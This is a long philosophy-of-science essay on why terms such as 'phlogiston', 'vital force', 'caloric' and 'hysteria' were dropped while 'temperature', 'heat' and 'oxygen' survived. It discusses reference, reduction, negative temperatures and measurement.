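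The chemist William Odling preferred chemical energy. In *On the Revived Theory of Phlogiston*, a lecture at the Royal Institution in London, Odling (1871) argued that Becher and Stahl had made an important discovery. They had seen that combustible things share a power which people can draw out and use, and which can pass from a combustible body to an incombustible one. Charcoal gets lighter when it burns and lead gets heavier, but in Odling's view they thought this difference trifling beside the likeness. He read them as indifferent to Newton's principle that weight measures the quantity of matter. If so, the claims about composition were never central to the theory, and the second and fourth sentences are roughly true. A fire does give off energy, and burning charcoal supplies the energy that separates tin from oxygen. But energy is not a substance, and the energy released when tin burns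 belongs to the tin and the oxygen together, so tin cannot burn in a vacuum.

In *The Anatomy of Science*, the American chemist Gilbert Lewis (1926) argued that the phlogiston chemists had grouped the right processes together, but failed because they explained them by the gain or loss of an almost weightless substance without realising that air takes part in the reaction. By his own day, chemists had learned that such processes do involve the gain or loss of something almost weightless, the electron. The online essay *Lost in Innovation* adds another point in favour of electrons. Phlogiston chemists explained the resemblances among metals by an ingredient that all metals share. Lavoisier's chemistry could not explain these resemblances, and physicists now trace many of them to free electrons.

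If each tin atom gives up four electrons, a kilogram of tin gives up about 18 milligrams of them, while 270 grams of oxygen combine with it. The electrons stay in the ash, closer to the oxygen atoms than to the tin. Sand, which doesn't burn, is as full of electrons as charcoal.

Energy and electrons each fit some of Stahl's claims about phlogiston but not others, and neither is clearly the better fit. Under Lewis's 1972 rule, a word with two equally good candidates has no referent. Lewis later leaned towards calling such a word ambiguous, but that would help only if both candidates fitted well enough, and it seems more reasonable to say that neither does. The theory mainly posited a substance whose departure turns a metal into its calx, and no such substance exists. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, is more generous, arguing that the theory got part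 of the causal structure of the world right and that one can regard some of its central terms as referring.

As with the physician's vital force, the choice hardly matters in practice to the smelter, who gets his tin either way. It matters more to a chemist who wants to collect a flask of phlogiston, because the chemist should collect hydrogen if Kirwan's identification is right but has nothing to collect if Odling's is.

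### Élan vital and entelechy

Bergson introduced élan vital in *Creative Evolution* (1907) to explain why separate lines of evolution arrive at similar complicated organs. His main example was the eye. Like a human eye, a scallop's eye has a lens and a retina whose light-sensitive cells are turned away from the light. Yet the ancestors of molluscs and vertebrates had separated long before either had such an eye. Bergson could not believe that accidental variations had accumulated in the same order twice. He proposed that life began with an impulse that passes from one generation of germ cells to the next through the bodies that carry them, and that causes the variations that produce new species. He warned that "impulse" was only an image, and that life was closer to something psychological.

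In 1888 Wilhelm Roux killed one cell of a two-celled frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other cell grew into half an embryo. Three years later the German embryologist Hans Driesch shook two-celled sea urchin embryos apart and found that each cell could grow into a whole but smaller larva. He argued that no machine could do this, since half a machine is not a smaller complete machine, so something else had to direct development. He called it entelechy, a word he took from Aristotle. He thought entelechy was neither a substance nor a form of energy, did not occupy space, and worked by holding back chemical reactions and releasing them at the right time.

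Embryologists gradually answered Driesch. In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold reported that a small piece of one newt embryo, transplanted into another, made the host's tissue form most of a second body. Within a decade, researchers found that even a killed transplant could have such effects, which pointed to chemical signals. Biologists also learned that each cell of an early embryo has a complete set of genes, so separating the cells does not divide the instructions. Driesch's premise about machines was therefore false of a machine in which every part has the full instructions. In 1969 Lewis Wolpert described how the concentration of a signal could indicate a cell's position. If the concentration falls from one end of the embryo to the other, whatever the embryo's size, a small embryo can form the complete pattern.

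Biologists solved Bergson's puzzle in much the same way. By the early 1930s mathematical geneticists had shown how natural selection could accumulate small random variations. Since light behaves in the same way for every animal, selection can favour similar eyes in distantly related ones. In the 1990s Walter Gehring and his colleagues found that a mouse gene involved in eye development could make flies grow extra fly eyes. So distantly related animals also share some of the genes for making eyes, inherited from a common ancestor. Together, selection and shared ancestry leave nothing for a vital impulse to explain.

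Evidence against the older vital force, which the physician of 1800 hoped to conserve, had appeared even earlier. In the 1890s Max Rubner measured the heat that dogs gave off and found that it matched the energy in their food to within about one per cent. There was no sign of a separate store of vital force that an illness or an operation could drain.

DNA is not a near-realizer for élan vital, although two of Bergson's claims are true of it. It passes from germ cell to germ cell through the bodies that carry them, and changes in it cause inherited variation. But Bergson's explanation of the eye depended on an impulse that gave variations in separate lineages a common tendency, and mutations have no such tendency. Without that claim nothing remains of his explanation, so biologists had good reason not to call DNA élan vital.

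Driesch's entelechy is a more extreme case than phlogiston. Phlogiston was supposed to be a substance, so chemists could at least compare it with substances they know. Driesch defined entelechy largely by what it was not. Anything a physicist or chemist could offer as a near-realizer would be a substance, a form of energy or at least something in space, and so would not fit the description. David Lewis thinks it reasonable to suppose that the same fundamental properties and laws occur in the living and the dead parts of the world. If he is right, living things have nothing extra that could be entelechy.

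Whether a term like "vital force" refers depends on how much people built into it. Bergson remarked that a vital principle may not explain much but is at least a label on our ignorance. A physician who used "vital force" only as a label for whatever distinguishes a living body from a corpse would have had a goal term that referred to the body's chemical and physical organisation. Most vitalists meant more than that, and the extra part turned out to be false.

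### Kuhn and the charge that reference fails too easily

Stich's worry about theories with a few false claims applies to the simplest form of the descriptive theory. Critics have thought that the descriptive theory also leads to incommensurability, the view that successive scientific theories have no common measure. Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) made the term famous. McDowell sets out the usual reading of Kuhn's argument, though he thinks that reading is mistaken. On that reading, the meaning of a scientific word depends on the whole theory in which it occurs, so a new theory changes the meaning of every word it keeps, and scientists have no neutral language of observation to fall back on. Lavoisier and Priestley would then not have disagreed about burning, because they would have been talking about different things. A smelter who adopted Lavoisier's chemistry could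 not have kept his goal of recovering tin.

The conclusion is hard to believe, and Lewis's version of the descriptive theory does not lead to it. His method defines only the new terms, using words that people already understood. Stahl and Lavoisier both understood "tin", "charcoal", "ash" and "heavier", and they could compare their theories by weighing things. Small errors in a theory are harmless too, if a near-realizer counts. Lewis also thought it odd to say that a word changes meaning whenever scientists revise a theory. If it did, two physicists who accept slightly different values for a constant would mean different things by the same words without noticing.

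The history of chemistry supports this reply. Blumenthal and Ladyman compare the theories of gases, calxes, acids, water and heat available in 1790–1791, using only information that chemists of the time could have had, and find that the comparison strongly favoured Lavoisier. Chemists changed sides one by one, mostly between 1785 and 1791. Kirwan's letters show that he gave up phlogiston because one particular claim of his failed, that hydrogen and oxygen could combine to form what is now called carbon dioxide. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Hasok Chang disputes how well the usual accounts of scientific method explain the change, and he believes chemists could have kept phlogiston. In the 1790s Priestley admitted that he hardly knew of anyone who still believed in it apart from his friends in Birmingham. He understood well what the others had come to believe and thought they were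 wrong.

Kuhn later said that he had never meant that scientists on two sides of a revolution cannot understand each other. McDowell explains that Kuhn came to describe incommensurability as local. It affects a cluster of kind terms that people learn together, while the words around them keep their meanings and allow the theories to be compared. A historian cannot translate "phlogiston" into modern chemistry word for word, but can learn the older language and explain it. Sankey replies that even within such clusters, a difference in meaning need not be a difference in reference, and that if two theories are about the same things, their claims can conflict. This reply works well for "metal", which Stahl and Lavoisier applied to nearly the same samples. It helps less with "phlogiston", which probably has no referent to share with a modern term.

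Lewis left open whether the terms of a revised theory take their meaning from the current version or keep the meaning that the first version gave them. If they keep the original meaning, a historian of physics knows more than a working physicist about what "electron" means, and people can be ignorant of the meanings of words they use every day. Someone whose goal is to remove lead from drinking water would be unaffected, since "lead" is much older than any theory of it. But on that view, someone whose goal is to protect a machine from stray electrons would be aiming at whatever comes nearest to fitting a theory from the 1890s, which they have probably never read. Lewis thought he could defend either answer if he accepted some unwelcome consequences, and he hoped that the truth lay in between.

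## The reductionist view: "temperature" survived because its laws could be derived

Pointing at a hot stove does little to fix what "temperature" refers to, because the stove, the iron and the fire are there too. Physicists also completely changed their minds about what makes a stove hot, yet they kept the word. Some philosophers of science think a term's survival depends on how much of the old theory as a whole scientists can recover from the new one. On this view, if scientists can derive nearly all the old laws, they have found out what the old term referred to, and if they can derive hardly any, they drop the term.

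### Nagel's two conditions

Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of reduction in *The Structure of Science* (1961). Some reductions are straightforward, as when Newton's mechanics described both Galileo's falling bodies and the motions of the planets in the same terms. Thermodynamics, the science of heat, is harder to reduce to mechanics because its laws contain the word "temperature" and the laws of mechanics do not. No one can validly deduce a substantive law about temperature from premises that never mention it.

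Nagel therefore set two formal conditions:

- Connectability: scientists must supply a bridge law for each term that the new theory lacks.
- Derivability: the old laws must follow logically from the new theory and the bridge laws together.

### The gas law, line by line

Nagel's main example is the ideal gas law, which physicists had established by experiment before they agreed that molecules exist:

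pV = NkT

p is the pressure of the gas, V its volume and N the number of molecules. T is the absolute temperature in kelvin, measured from absolute zero (−273.15 °C), and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

Suppose a cubic box with sides of length L contains N molecules of mass m. The molecules are tiny compared with the distances between them, bounce off the walls without losing energy, and obey Newton's laws.

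1. A molecule that hits the right-hand wall at speed vₓ bounces back at the same speed, so it gives the wall a momentum of 2mvₓ.
2. It crosses the box, returns, and hits the same wall again after a time 2L/vₓ.
3. Force is momentum transferred per unit of time, so the molecule's average force on the wall is 2mvₓ ÷ (2L/vₓ) = mvₓ²/L.
4. All N molecules together exert a force of Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/L, where the angle brackets mean an average over the molecules.
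5. Pressure is force divided by area. The wall's area is L² and the volume V is L³, so p = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/V.
6. The molecules have no preferred direction, so ⟨vₓ²⟩ is one third of ⟨v²⟩, the average of the squared total speed. Hence pV = ⅓Nm⟨v²⟩.
7. Write K for the mean kinetic energy of a molecule, ½m⟨v²⟩. Then pV = ⅔NK.

The sixth step depends on a statistical assumption about the molecules, which Newton's laws do not supply. Temperature has not appeared anywhere. But the last line and the gas law can both be true only if ⅔K = kT, that is, if

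K = (3/2)kT

This is the bridge law. If we add it to the last line, the gas law follows.

At 300 K, or 27 °C, K is 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A nitrogen molecule with that energy moves at about 517 metres per second. A helium atom, with one-seventh the mass, moves at about 1,370 metres per second. A cubic metre of nitrogen at normal density contains about 2.4 × 10²⁵ molecules, so the last line gives a pressure of about 100,000 pascals, which is atmospheric pressure.

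The bridge law doesn't state what "temperature" means, since people who remark that the milk is at 10 °C are not talking about molecules. Anderson explains in *The Reduction of Theories* that Nagel allowed two other readings. The law is a convention if physicists can find K only by measuring T, but a factual hypothesis that might have been false if they can find K in some other way. Physicists have since timed molecules in flight, which favours the factual reading. Butterfield and Gomes side with Lewis, who thought that scientists can deduce such identities instead of postulating them. In a gas, mean kinetic energy plays the role that the laws of heat give to temperature, so there the two are identical.

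According to *Informal reduction*, Nagel doubted that most physicists would count deriving the gas law alone as a reduction of thermodynamics. The kinetic theory also implies that a mole of helium needs 12.5 joules to warm by one degree at constant volume, which matches experiment. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell used the theory to show that the viscosity of a gas does not depend on its pressure. He found this hard to believe, but later confirmed it by experiment.

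### From smooth reduction to replacement

The gas law is not quite true. At 300 K and 50 times atmospheric pressure, carbon dioxide takes up roughly 30 per cent less room than the law predicts. Paul Churchland (1985), in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States*, points out that this is awkward for Nagel. Anything that follows from true premises is true, so if scientists deduce a false law from a new theory, at least one premise must be false. The false premise can be a simplifying assumption, such as that molecules have no size. But that explanation doesn't help when the old theory describes things that do not exist, because no true bridge law can identify them with anything.

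Endicott's *Reinforcing the Three 'R's* describes later versions of reductionism. Kenneth Schaffner proposed in 1967 that scientists deduce a corrected version of the old theory, which must be strongly analogous to the original. He later allowed weak analogies too, and said they justify replacing the old theory's ontology. The New Wave reductionists (Clifford Hooker, Paul and Patricia Churchland, and John Bickle) added that the corrected version must use only the new theory's vocabulary.

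Churchland would call the last line of the derivation, pV = ⅔NK, an image of the gas law. It has the same form and makes the same predictions, but it contains no word for temperature. Pairing K with (3/2)kT shows which words to exchange to get the old law back, but it doesn't yet amount to a claim that temperature is kinetic energy. For Churchland, that claim needs a smooth reduction, in which most of the old principles have close counterparts and the simplifying assumptions are not wildly false.

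The result is a scale. Churchland and Churchland (1999), in *Intertheoretic Reduction*, put temperature at the smooth end, together with light. At the other end are phlogiston, the four humours of medieval medicine and the crystal spheres that were supposed to carry the planets. Their middle case is Newton's mechanics. Newton thought a body's mass and length belonged to the body alone, whereas in Einstein's theory they are relative to a frame of reference, roughly a state of motion from which someone measures. (Most physicists now use "mass" for rest mass, which is the same in every frame, so "mass" may have survived better than the Churchlands suggest.)

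The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* reports that the main complaint against the New Wave comes from Endicott, who argues that its account is very close to Nagel's at the smooth end of its scale and describes replacement, which is not reduction, at the other. Endicott also objects that the scale has no place for a theory that scientists can neither reduce nor replace, as may be true of parts of psychology. *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann, 2010) defends Nagel, arguing that the supposed difficulties with his account either disappear on inspection or are substantive philosophical questions that do not refute it.

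The harder question for goal terms is where on the scale they stop referring. Churchland writes of "comparative smoothness" but gives no threshold, and David Lewis had the same problem with near-realizers.

### Caloric went and heat stayed

Caloric theory tests the scale, since much of the theory survived but caloric did not. Lavoisier and others held that heat was an elastic fluid, caloric, that flowed from warmer bodies to colder ones. They thought its particles repelled each other and were attracted to ordinary matter. *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames* (Schurz and Votsis, 2014) compares two of the theory's successes with the modern explanations. For example, caloric theorists said that a heated body expanded because added caloric pushed it outwards. Physicists now say that its atoms move more vigorously and push its boundaries outwards. The cause is different,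 but in both explanations an increase in something inside the body raises the pressure and hence the volume.

The other success was latent heat. Joseph Black noticed in the eighteenth century that melting ice stays at the same temperature while it is being heated. He inferred that some of the heat takes a hidden form that a thermometer cannot register. Melting a kilogram of ice takes as much heat as warming the resulting water by 80 degrees. Physicists kept Black's distinction and now say that the energy loosens the bonds between molecules.

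Churchland therefore grants the caloric theory a "moderately impressive reduction". Yet nobody concludes that caloric exists, because the theorists' further claim that it could be neither created nor destroyed turned out to be false. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that a blunt borer grinding against a cannon would produce heat for as long as horses turned it, whereas a conserved fluid in the metal would eventually run out. In the 1840s James Joule found that a given amount of work always produces the same amount of heat, with about 4.2 joules needed to warm a gram of water by one degree Celsius.

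Dropping the word "caloric" seems right, because there is no such fluid and the two things that come closest to fitting the theory each fit only part of it. One is entropy, which the physicist Hugh Callendar argued in 1911 was the caloric in Sadi Carnot's theory of steam engines. Caloric was supposed to be conserved, but entropy is conserved only in ideal cases, such as a perfectly efficient engine, because friction creates it. The other is energy, which is always conserved but is not always heat.

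"Heat" was a phenomenon term. People used it for what they felt near a fire, and its meaning never included a theory of fluids. Physicists have since narrowed it, and strictly use it only for energy that passes from a hotter body to a colder one. Even so, someone who wanted to keep heat in a house in 1790 wanted the same thing as someone who insulates a loft today. The case is awkward for the reductionist view because counting the recovered laws does not separate "caloric" from "heat". One also has to know which claims were essential to the term, and the derivations do not show this.

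### Where the kinetic identity breaks down

"Temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy" is the textbook example of a successful identification, and outside gases it is often false.

The electrons that carry electric current in copper move through the metal somewhat like a gas. No two electrons can occupy the same quantum state, so once the low-energy states are full, the remaining electrons must have higher energies, however cold the metal is. In the simplest model, the current-carrying electrons have a mean kinetic energy of about 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, 109 times (3/2)kT at 300 K. If the bridge law for gases held here, these electrons in a copper spoon at 300 K would be at about 33,000 K. In fact they are at 300 K like the rest of the spoon, and no heat flows from them to the atoms around them. Cooling the spoon to absolute zero would reduce their mean kinetic energy by less than a hundredth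 of one per cent.

Confined atoms also keep moving at absolute zero, and physicists call this zero-point motion. Atoms in liquid helium close to absolute zero have the same mean kinetic energy as atoms in a gas at about 9 K.

The Churchlands acknowledge other exceptions. In a solid, the energy of the vibrating atoms switches between kinetic and potential forms. A very hot plasma has no molecules. An evacuated oven contains no matter, but the radiation that fills it has a temperature, which depends on how its energy is spread over wavelengths. At 300 K this radiation is strongest at a wavelength of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

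They answer that reductions can be specific to a domain, so temperature is one thing in a gas and another in a solid or a vacuum. All of these count as temperatures because they interact and obey the same laws of equilibrium. This is a good answer, but it gives up the simple identity between temperature and mean kinetic energy. The cases share a role in the laws of equilibrium, and mean kinetic energy fills that role in a gas.

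Needham denies the identity even for gases. He argues that gas temperature is not reducible to average molecular kinetic energy once one includes every condition the reducing theory needs. Equilibrium is one condition that matters. A beam of molecules all flying in the same direction at the same speed has a mean kinetic energy, but it has no temperature in the ordinary sense until collisions scatter the molecules.

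### Temperature from entropy and energy

Physicists have a definition that covers all these cases:

1/T = ∂S/∂U

A body's temperature T is given by 1/T = ∂S/∂U, where U is the body's energy and S is its entropy, which is k times the natural logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements open to it. The right-hand side is the rate at which entropy rises as one adds energy and keeps everything else, such as volume, fixed. One joule adds 1/300 of a joule per kelvin to a body's entropy at 300 K, and 1/400 at 400 K. A joule that passes from the hotter body to the colder one therefore raises the total entropy by about 0.0008 joules per kelvin. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy does not fall, so heat flows from hot to cold until the temperatures are equal.

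The kinetic identity follows from the general definition as a special case. For an ideal gas of single atoms, the part of the entropy that depends on energy is (3/2)Nk ln U. Its rate of change with energy is (3/2)Nk/U, which equals 1/T by definition, so U = (3/2)NkT and the average energy per atom is (3/2)kT. This bridge law doesn't hold for electrons in copper because their entropy depends on energy differently.

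It also allows temperatures below absolute zero. Suppose that each of N atomic nuclei in a magnetic field has energy 0 or ε, depending on which way it points. Their temperature does not depend on how they move about. There is only one arrangement with all of them in the lower state. The number of arrangements is greatest when half are in the upper state and falls beyond that, where the temperature is negative.

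| Share in the upper state | Entropy per nucleus, in units of k | Temperature, in units of ε/k |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.46 |
| 25% | 0.562 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.693 | infinite |
| 75% | 0.562 | −0.91 |
| 90% | 0.325 | −0.46 |

Past the halfway point, extra energy lowers the entropy, so T is negative. These states are hotter than any at a positive temperature. If a sample with 75 per cent of its nuclei in the upper state touches one of the same size with 25 per cent, energy flows from the first to the second until both are at 50 per cent, and both gain entropy. The table therefore runs from coldest to hottest, with the scale passing through infinity at the halfway point.

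The halfway point exists only because the nuclei have a maximum energy. Gas molecules can always move faster, so a gas cannot reach a negative temperature in this way. *An Extended Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2025) adds that a system at a negative temperature must be isolated from everything at a positive temperature, or it will lose its energy. Edward Purcell and Robert Pound first produced a negative temperature in 1951, in the nuclei of a lithium fluoride crystal. Physicists have since reported negative temperatures in cold atoms, superfluids and light, and *Spatio-temporal equilibrium thermodynamics of guided optical waves at positive and negative temperatures* (2025) describes the concept as "now broadly accepted".

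### The dispute over negative temperatures

Dunkel and Hilbert (2013), in *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures*, argued that negative absolute temperatures do not exist. They objected to the definition of entropy, not to the reported behavior of the nuclei. That definition comes from Ludwig Boltzmann and counts the arrangements at a given energy. They preferred one from Josiah Willard Gibbs, which counts the arrangements at that energy and all lower ones. That total can never fall as energy rises, so the temperature stays positive.

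They had a point about very small systems. If one particle with energy E moves back and forth along a line between two walls, its mean energy should be ½kT, so T should be 2E/k. Gibbs's definition gives this value, but Boltzmann's gives −2E/k, which is absurd for a particle whose energy has no upper limit.

Critics replied that Gibbs's definition fails to predict where heat will go, which is what people most need temperature for. In a large sample of nuclei, nearly all the arrangements are at energies close to the halfway point, so above it the Gibbs entropy stays at 0.693 per nucleus. *On the dispute between Boltzmann and Gibbs entropy* (2016) shows that the inverse temperature is therefore zero throughout that range. A sample with 90 per cent in the upper state and one with 75 per cent are then both infinitely hot, and no heat should flow between them. In fact, heat flows from the 90 per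 cent sample to the other.

Frenkel and Warren (2014), in *Gibbs, Boltzmann, and negative temperatures*, conclude that Gibbs's entropy does not satisfy the second law. They add that Boltzmann's entropy passes Dunkel and Hilbert's own consistency test when the system is large. *Critique of the Gibbs volume entropy and its implication* (2015) reaches the same conclusion with a calculation for two-level systems. Baldovin, Iubini and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Mechanics of Systems with Negative Temperature*, review the debate and find negative temperatures consistent with thermodynamics.

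The critics have the better case for large systems, but some old laws need amending. Thermodynamics textbooks rule out an engine that takes heat from a single body and turns all of it into work, but such an engine is possible with a body at negative temperature. In *Work extraction from a single negative-temperature bath*, Bauer (2026) proposes keeping the second law by assigning the collection of working machines its own temperature, lower than the body's, so that the work counts as heat flowing from hot to cold.

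The two definitions of "temperature" agree for every ordinary body, so neither the derivation of the gas law nor any experiment on gases could have settled which one to use. Physicists chose by deciding which of the word's earlier roles mattered most.

### Chang's rival explanation: thermometers

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) suggests that the word survived for a different reason. On his account, people had made "temperature" a stable concept by improving their instruments, well before anyone derived its laws from the motion of molecules.

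This was difficult because they had no independent standard. To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, you already need to know the temperature. Even the boiling point of water was unreliable. In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc removed the dissolved air from water and heated it to 112 °C before it boiled. A Royal Society committee recommended in 1777 that instrument makers put the thermometer in the steam, because its temperature is steadier than the water's.

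In the 1840s Victor Regnault compared thermometers without relying on any theory of heat, requiring only that thermometers of one type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined absolute temperature using an ideal heat engine. The ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat the engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. This definition does not refer to molecules. Each standard started from an earlier one and then corrected it, beginning with the feeling of hot and cold. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration.

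Nagel had similarly imagined a person who understands "temperature" only as what a mercury thermometer shows. This person hears of a substance that melts at 15,000 degrees. Mercury boils a little above 350 °C, so the claim sounds meaningless to them. It makes sense once they learn that electrical resistance and other properties also vary with temperature, and that laws connect measurements of these properties with mercury readings. All this happens within the physics of heat, before any reduction to mechanics.

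The order of events supports Chang. Physicists had a usable absolute scale by the 1850s, but some eminent scientists still doubted that atoms existed around 1900. The reduction of thermodynamics is arguably still incomplete. Dizadji-Bahmani (2012) examined two derivations of the second law from statistical mechanics and judged them only partially successful, yet physicists have kept using "temperature".

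But measurement can't be the whole explanation. Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace measured what they took to be caloric by the amount of ice it melted. Their method was sound, and the numbers survived as measurements of heat, but caloric was dropped. A word seems to survive when good instruments measure the quantity it names, even if the theory of what that quantity is does not. The derivation also explains why thermometers made of mercury, air and platinum agree, and why any small part of a gas gives nearly the same reading as the rest. The second fact makes temperature a favourite example of what some AI researchers call a "natural latent".

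### What "raise the temperature" asks for

The householder of 1800 can ignore all this, because in a room full of air, whatever raises the thermometer reading also raises the mean kinetic energy of the molecules and makes heat flow from the air to colder things.

In a block of copper, mean kinetic energy can rise while the temperature stays the same. Suppose someone builds a machine to raise the block's temperature and writes the goal as "increase the mean kinetic energy of the particles", much as de Blanc's programmers wrote theirs in terms of atoms. The machine could squeeze the block in a cooled press. Reducing the volume by 1 per cent at a constant 300 K raises the mean kinetic energy of the conduction electrons by about 0.7 per cent, over a hundred times what they would gain if the block warmed from absolute zero to room temperature. The block would feel no hotter, and nobody who had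 asked for a higher temperature would accept the result. So people apply the ordinary word "temperature" according to thermometer readings and the flow of heat, even where these conflict with the well-known identification of temperature with mean kinetic energy.

Nuclei at −300 K are a harder case, because ordinary usage doesn't settle what raising their temperature means. Taking energy from them until they reach 300 K increases T but makes them colder. Adding energy until they reach −200 K also increases T, but makes them hotter. A technician who wants the nuclei to heat something else should add energy, and so should go by −1/T, which always rises from colder to hotter. If Dunkel and Hilbert are right, the instruction to raise the temperature can't be followed, because a large sample with more than half its maximum energy is already as hot as it can be. The householder's purpose doesn't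 decide between these readings, and it may not have been about temperature, since a person who wants warmth can feel colder in a draughty room at 21 degrees than in a still one at 19.

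## The view that survival is partly a decision

Several philosophers think that scientists often make choices like the one between Boltzmann's and Gibbs's definitions of temperature, sometimes without noticing, even in cases that textbooks present as plain discoveries. For example, they doubt that the facts about burning were enough to make chemists keep the word "oxygen" and drop "phlogiston".

### Oxygen after Lavoisier

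Lavoisier made the name "oxygen" from Greek words for "acid-maker", because he thought oxygen made acids acidic. He knew of acids that yielded no oxygen, such as muriatic acid, but he expected better techniques to extract it. He even listed the "muriatic radical", the part that would be left once the oxygen was removed, among his elements. In 1810 Humphry Davy argued that muriatic acid consists of hydrogen and chlorine. Chemists now call it hydrochloric acid, and it contains no oxygen.

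Lavoisier also thought that oxygen gas was a compound of "oxygen base" and caloric, and that a fire is hot because the burning body takes up the base and releases the caloric. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* recounts that chemists of the time already knew of problems with this explanation. Gunpowder burns without air, using oxygen that is already in a solid. Charcoal gives off plenty of heat even though it burns to a gas, which should have kept its caloric.

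Lavoisier was wrong about acids and caloric, both central to his idea of oxygen, and modern chemists define oxygen in a way he could not have understood, as the element whose atoms have eight protons. Yet nobody says that his oxygen did not exist. In *The Persistence of Epistemic Objects Through Scientific Change*, Chang (2011) argues that what lasted was a set of operations that people can repeat. Anyone can heat the red calx of mercury, collect the gas that comes off, see a candle burn brilliantly in it, and explode it with hydrogen to make water. Priestley collected the gas this way in 1774 and found it, by his own test, four or five times as good as common air.

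According to Chang, phlogiston had repeatable operations too. Heating a calx with charcoal still produces metal. In 1783 Priestley heated the calx of lead in inflammable air (hydrogen), inside an upturned glass standing in water. The calx turned into lead, the gas shrank and the water rose in the glass, as he would have expected if the calx was absorbing phlogiston. Chang therefore sees no consistent principle for keeping one word and dropping the other. Scientists should have kept both if a word stays when its operations survive, or dropped both if a word goes when the theory around it turns out to be false.

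The word "oxygen" even entered English science together with the mistake about acids. Aguilar-Valdez and Degaetano-Ortlieb (2026), in *Modeling Changing Scientific Concepts with Complex Networks*, used a statistical model to group the vocabulary of 2,337 Royal Society texts from the 1750s to the 1800s. In the 1780s the relevant group of words centred on "air". By the 1800s it centred on "acid"; "oxygen" had appeared near its edge, and "phlogiston" and "calx" had dropped out of it.

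But a principle does seem to separate "phlogiston" from "oxygen", and Priestley's experiment with lead illustrates it. The hydrogen combined with oxygen from the calx to form water, rather than going into the metal. The water was easy to miss because the glass already stood in water. When a smelter uses charcoal, the carbon carries the oxygen away, and no hydrogen need be present. The operations that chemists associated with phlogiston reliably produce metal, but no one substance passes into the metal in all of them, whereas the operations associated with oxygen give the same gas whether it comes from calx of mercury, saltpetre or water. A causal theorist can say that "oxygen" named that gas, whatever Lavoisier believed about it.

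This reply is weaker in the case of chemists who used "phlogiston" as a name for hydrogen. Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, points out that several prominent phlogiston theorists did so, and that the identification was fairly well entrenched by the early nineteenth century. He concludes that chemists were rational to drop phlogiston but would also have been rational to keep it. If they had kept it, textbooks might now say that water consists of phlogiston and oxygen, and that Stahl was wrong about what phlogiston does in metals.

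### How free the chemists were

Chang believes that keeping phlogiston would have helped scientists reach the ideas of energy and the electron sooner. Hricko thinks this unlikely. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, objects that Chang has to pick one conception of phlogiston out of many. The connection with electrons works only if phlogiston is a weightless fluid, but Cavendish and Kirwan at times identified it with a gas that chemists can weigh. Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on the links between phlogiston and electricity, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's system suited his electrical research better.

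Kusch grants, for the sake of argument, that experiments and theory alone did not compel anyone to give up phlogiston. He thinks chemists had overwhelming reasons to do so anyway, because they also had to judge whose reports to trust. In 1790 and 1791 several German chemists claimed that freshly made calx of mercury gave off no oxygen when heated, and that Lavoisier must have used old calx that had absorbed water. Sigismund Hermbstädt repeated the experiment many times in Berlin in 1793 before more than a dozen witnesses, including his opponents' students, and his opponents supplied some of the calx. Each time he obtained oxygen that weighed as much as the calx had lost, and his opponents' resistance faltered within months.

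Kusch also cites a count of French authors. Forty-five had accepted the main points of Lavoisier's system by 1789, another 24 declared their support in the 1790s, and six continued to resist after 1789. Their decisions were hardly arbitrary, since they were responding to real differences in how well the two sides' experiments held up.

### Hysteria and the phlogiston model

People who want science to drop a concept, whether it is the self, mental illness or general intelligence, often compare it to phlogiston. Ludwig (2013), in *Hysteria, race, and phlogiston*, thinks that the comparison rests on an oversimplified picture, which he calls the phlogiston model. It has four parts:

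1. An older theory posits something that a newer theory rejects and cannot identify with anything of its own.
2. The newer theory is better justified.
3. The thing does not exist, so its name fails to refer.
4. The thing belonged to an elaborate theory and seemed to explain something.

Hysteria was among the best-known diagnoses of the late nineteenth century. The Paris neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot traced it to a defect of the nervous system and kept adding varieties, such as hysterical fever, hysterical tic and hysterical anorexia. Psychiatrists now have many diagnoses for the patients he and his contemporaries called hysterical, including some forms of epilepsy, schizophrenia and advanced syphilis of the nervous system. They cannot identify hysteria with each of these, because then epilepsy would be identical with schizophrenia. Nor can they sensibly identify it with the whole collection,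 since Charcot's contemporaries did not use the word to mean a set of unrelated diseases. So the first two parts of the model fit this case fairly well.

Ludwig argues that the third, "hysteria", does not. Doctors used the word for paralyses, seizures and other symptoms that patients really had and still have, never for a hypothetical substance. Psychiatrists gave it up because narrower diagnoses were better for predicting the course of an illness and choosing a treatment, and because of its history as a label for women. This makes the change a case of redescription.

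Ludwig cites a survey of neurology textbooks in British libraries, in which hysteria took up 3.7 per cent of the text between 1877 and 1900 and 0.5 per cent between 1950 and 2005. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual replaced hysteria with conversion disorder and several other diagnoses. *Asserting a Functional Neurological Symptom Disorder with a Complementary Diagnostic Approach* reports that the manual's fifth edition introduced the name "functional neurological symptom disorder" for conversion disorder.

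In *Diagnosis of hysteria* (1964), the British psychiatrist Eliot Slater called hysteria a myth and wrote that the only thing the patients could be shown to have in common was that they were all patients. He presumably accepted that many of them were ill but doubted that they shared an illness. Some researchers still think there is a family resemblance. *Meta‐Analysis of Comorbidities Among Hysteriform Disorders* (2026) groups symptoms such as paralysis and blindness with disturbances of memory and identity as the core of classical hysteria.

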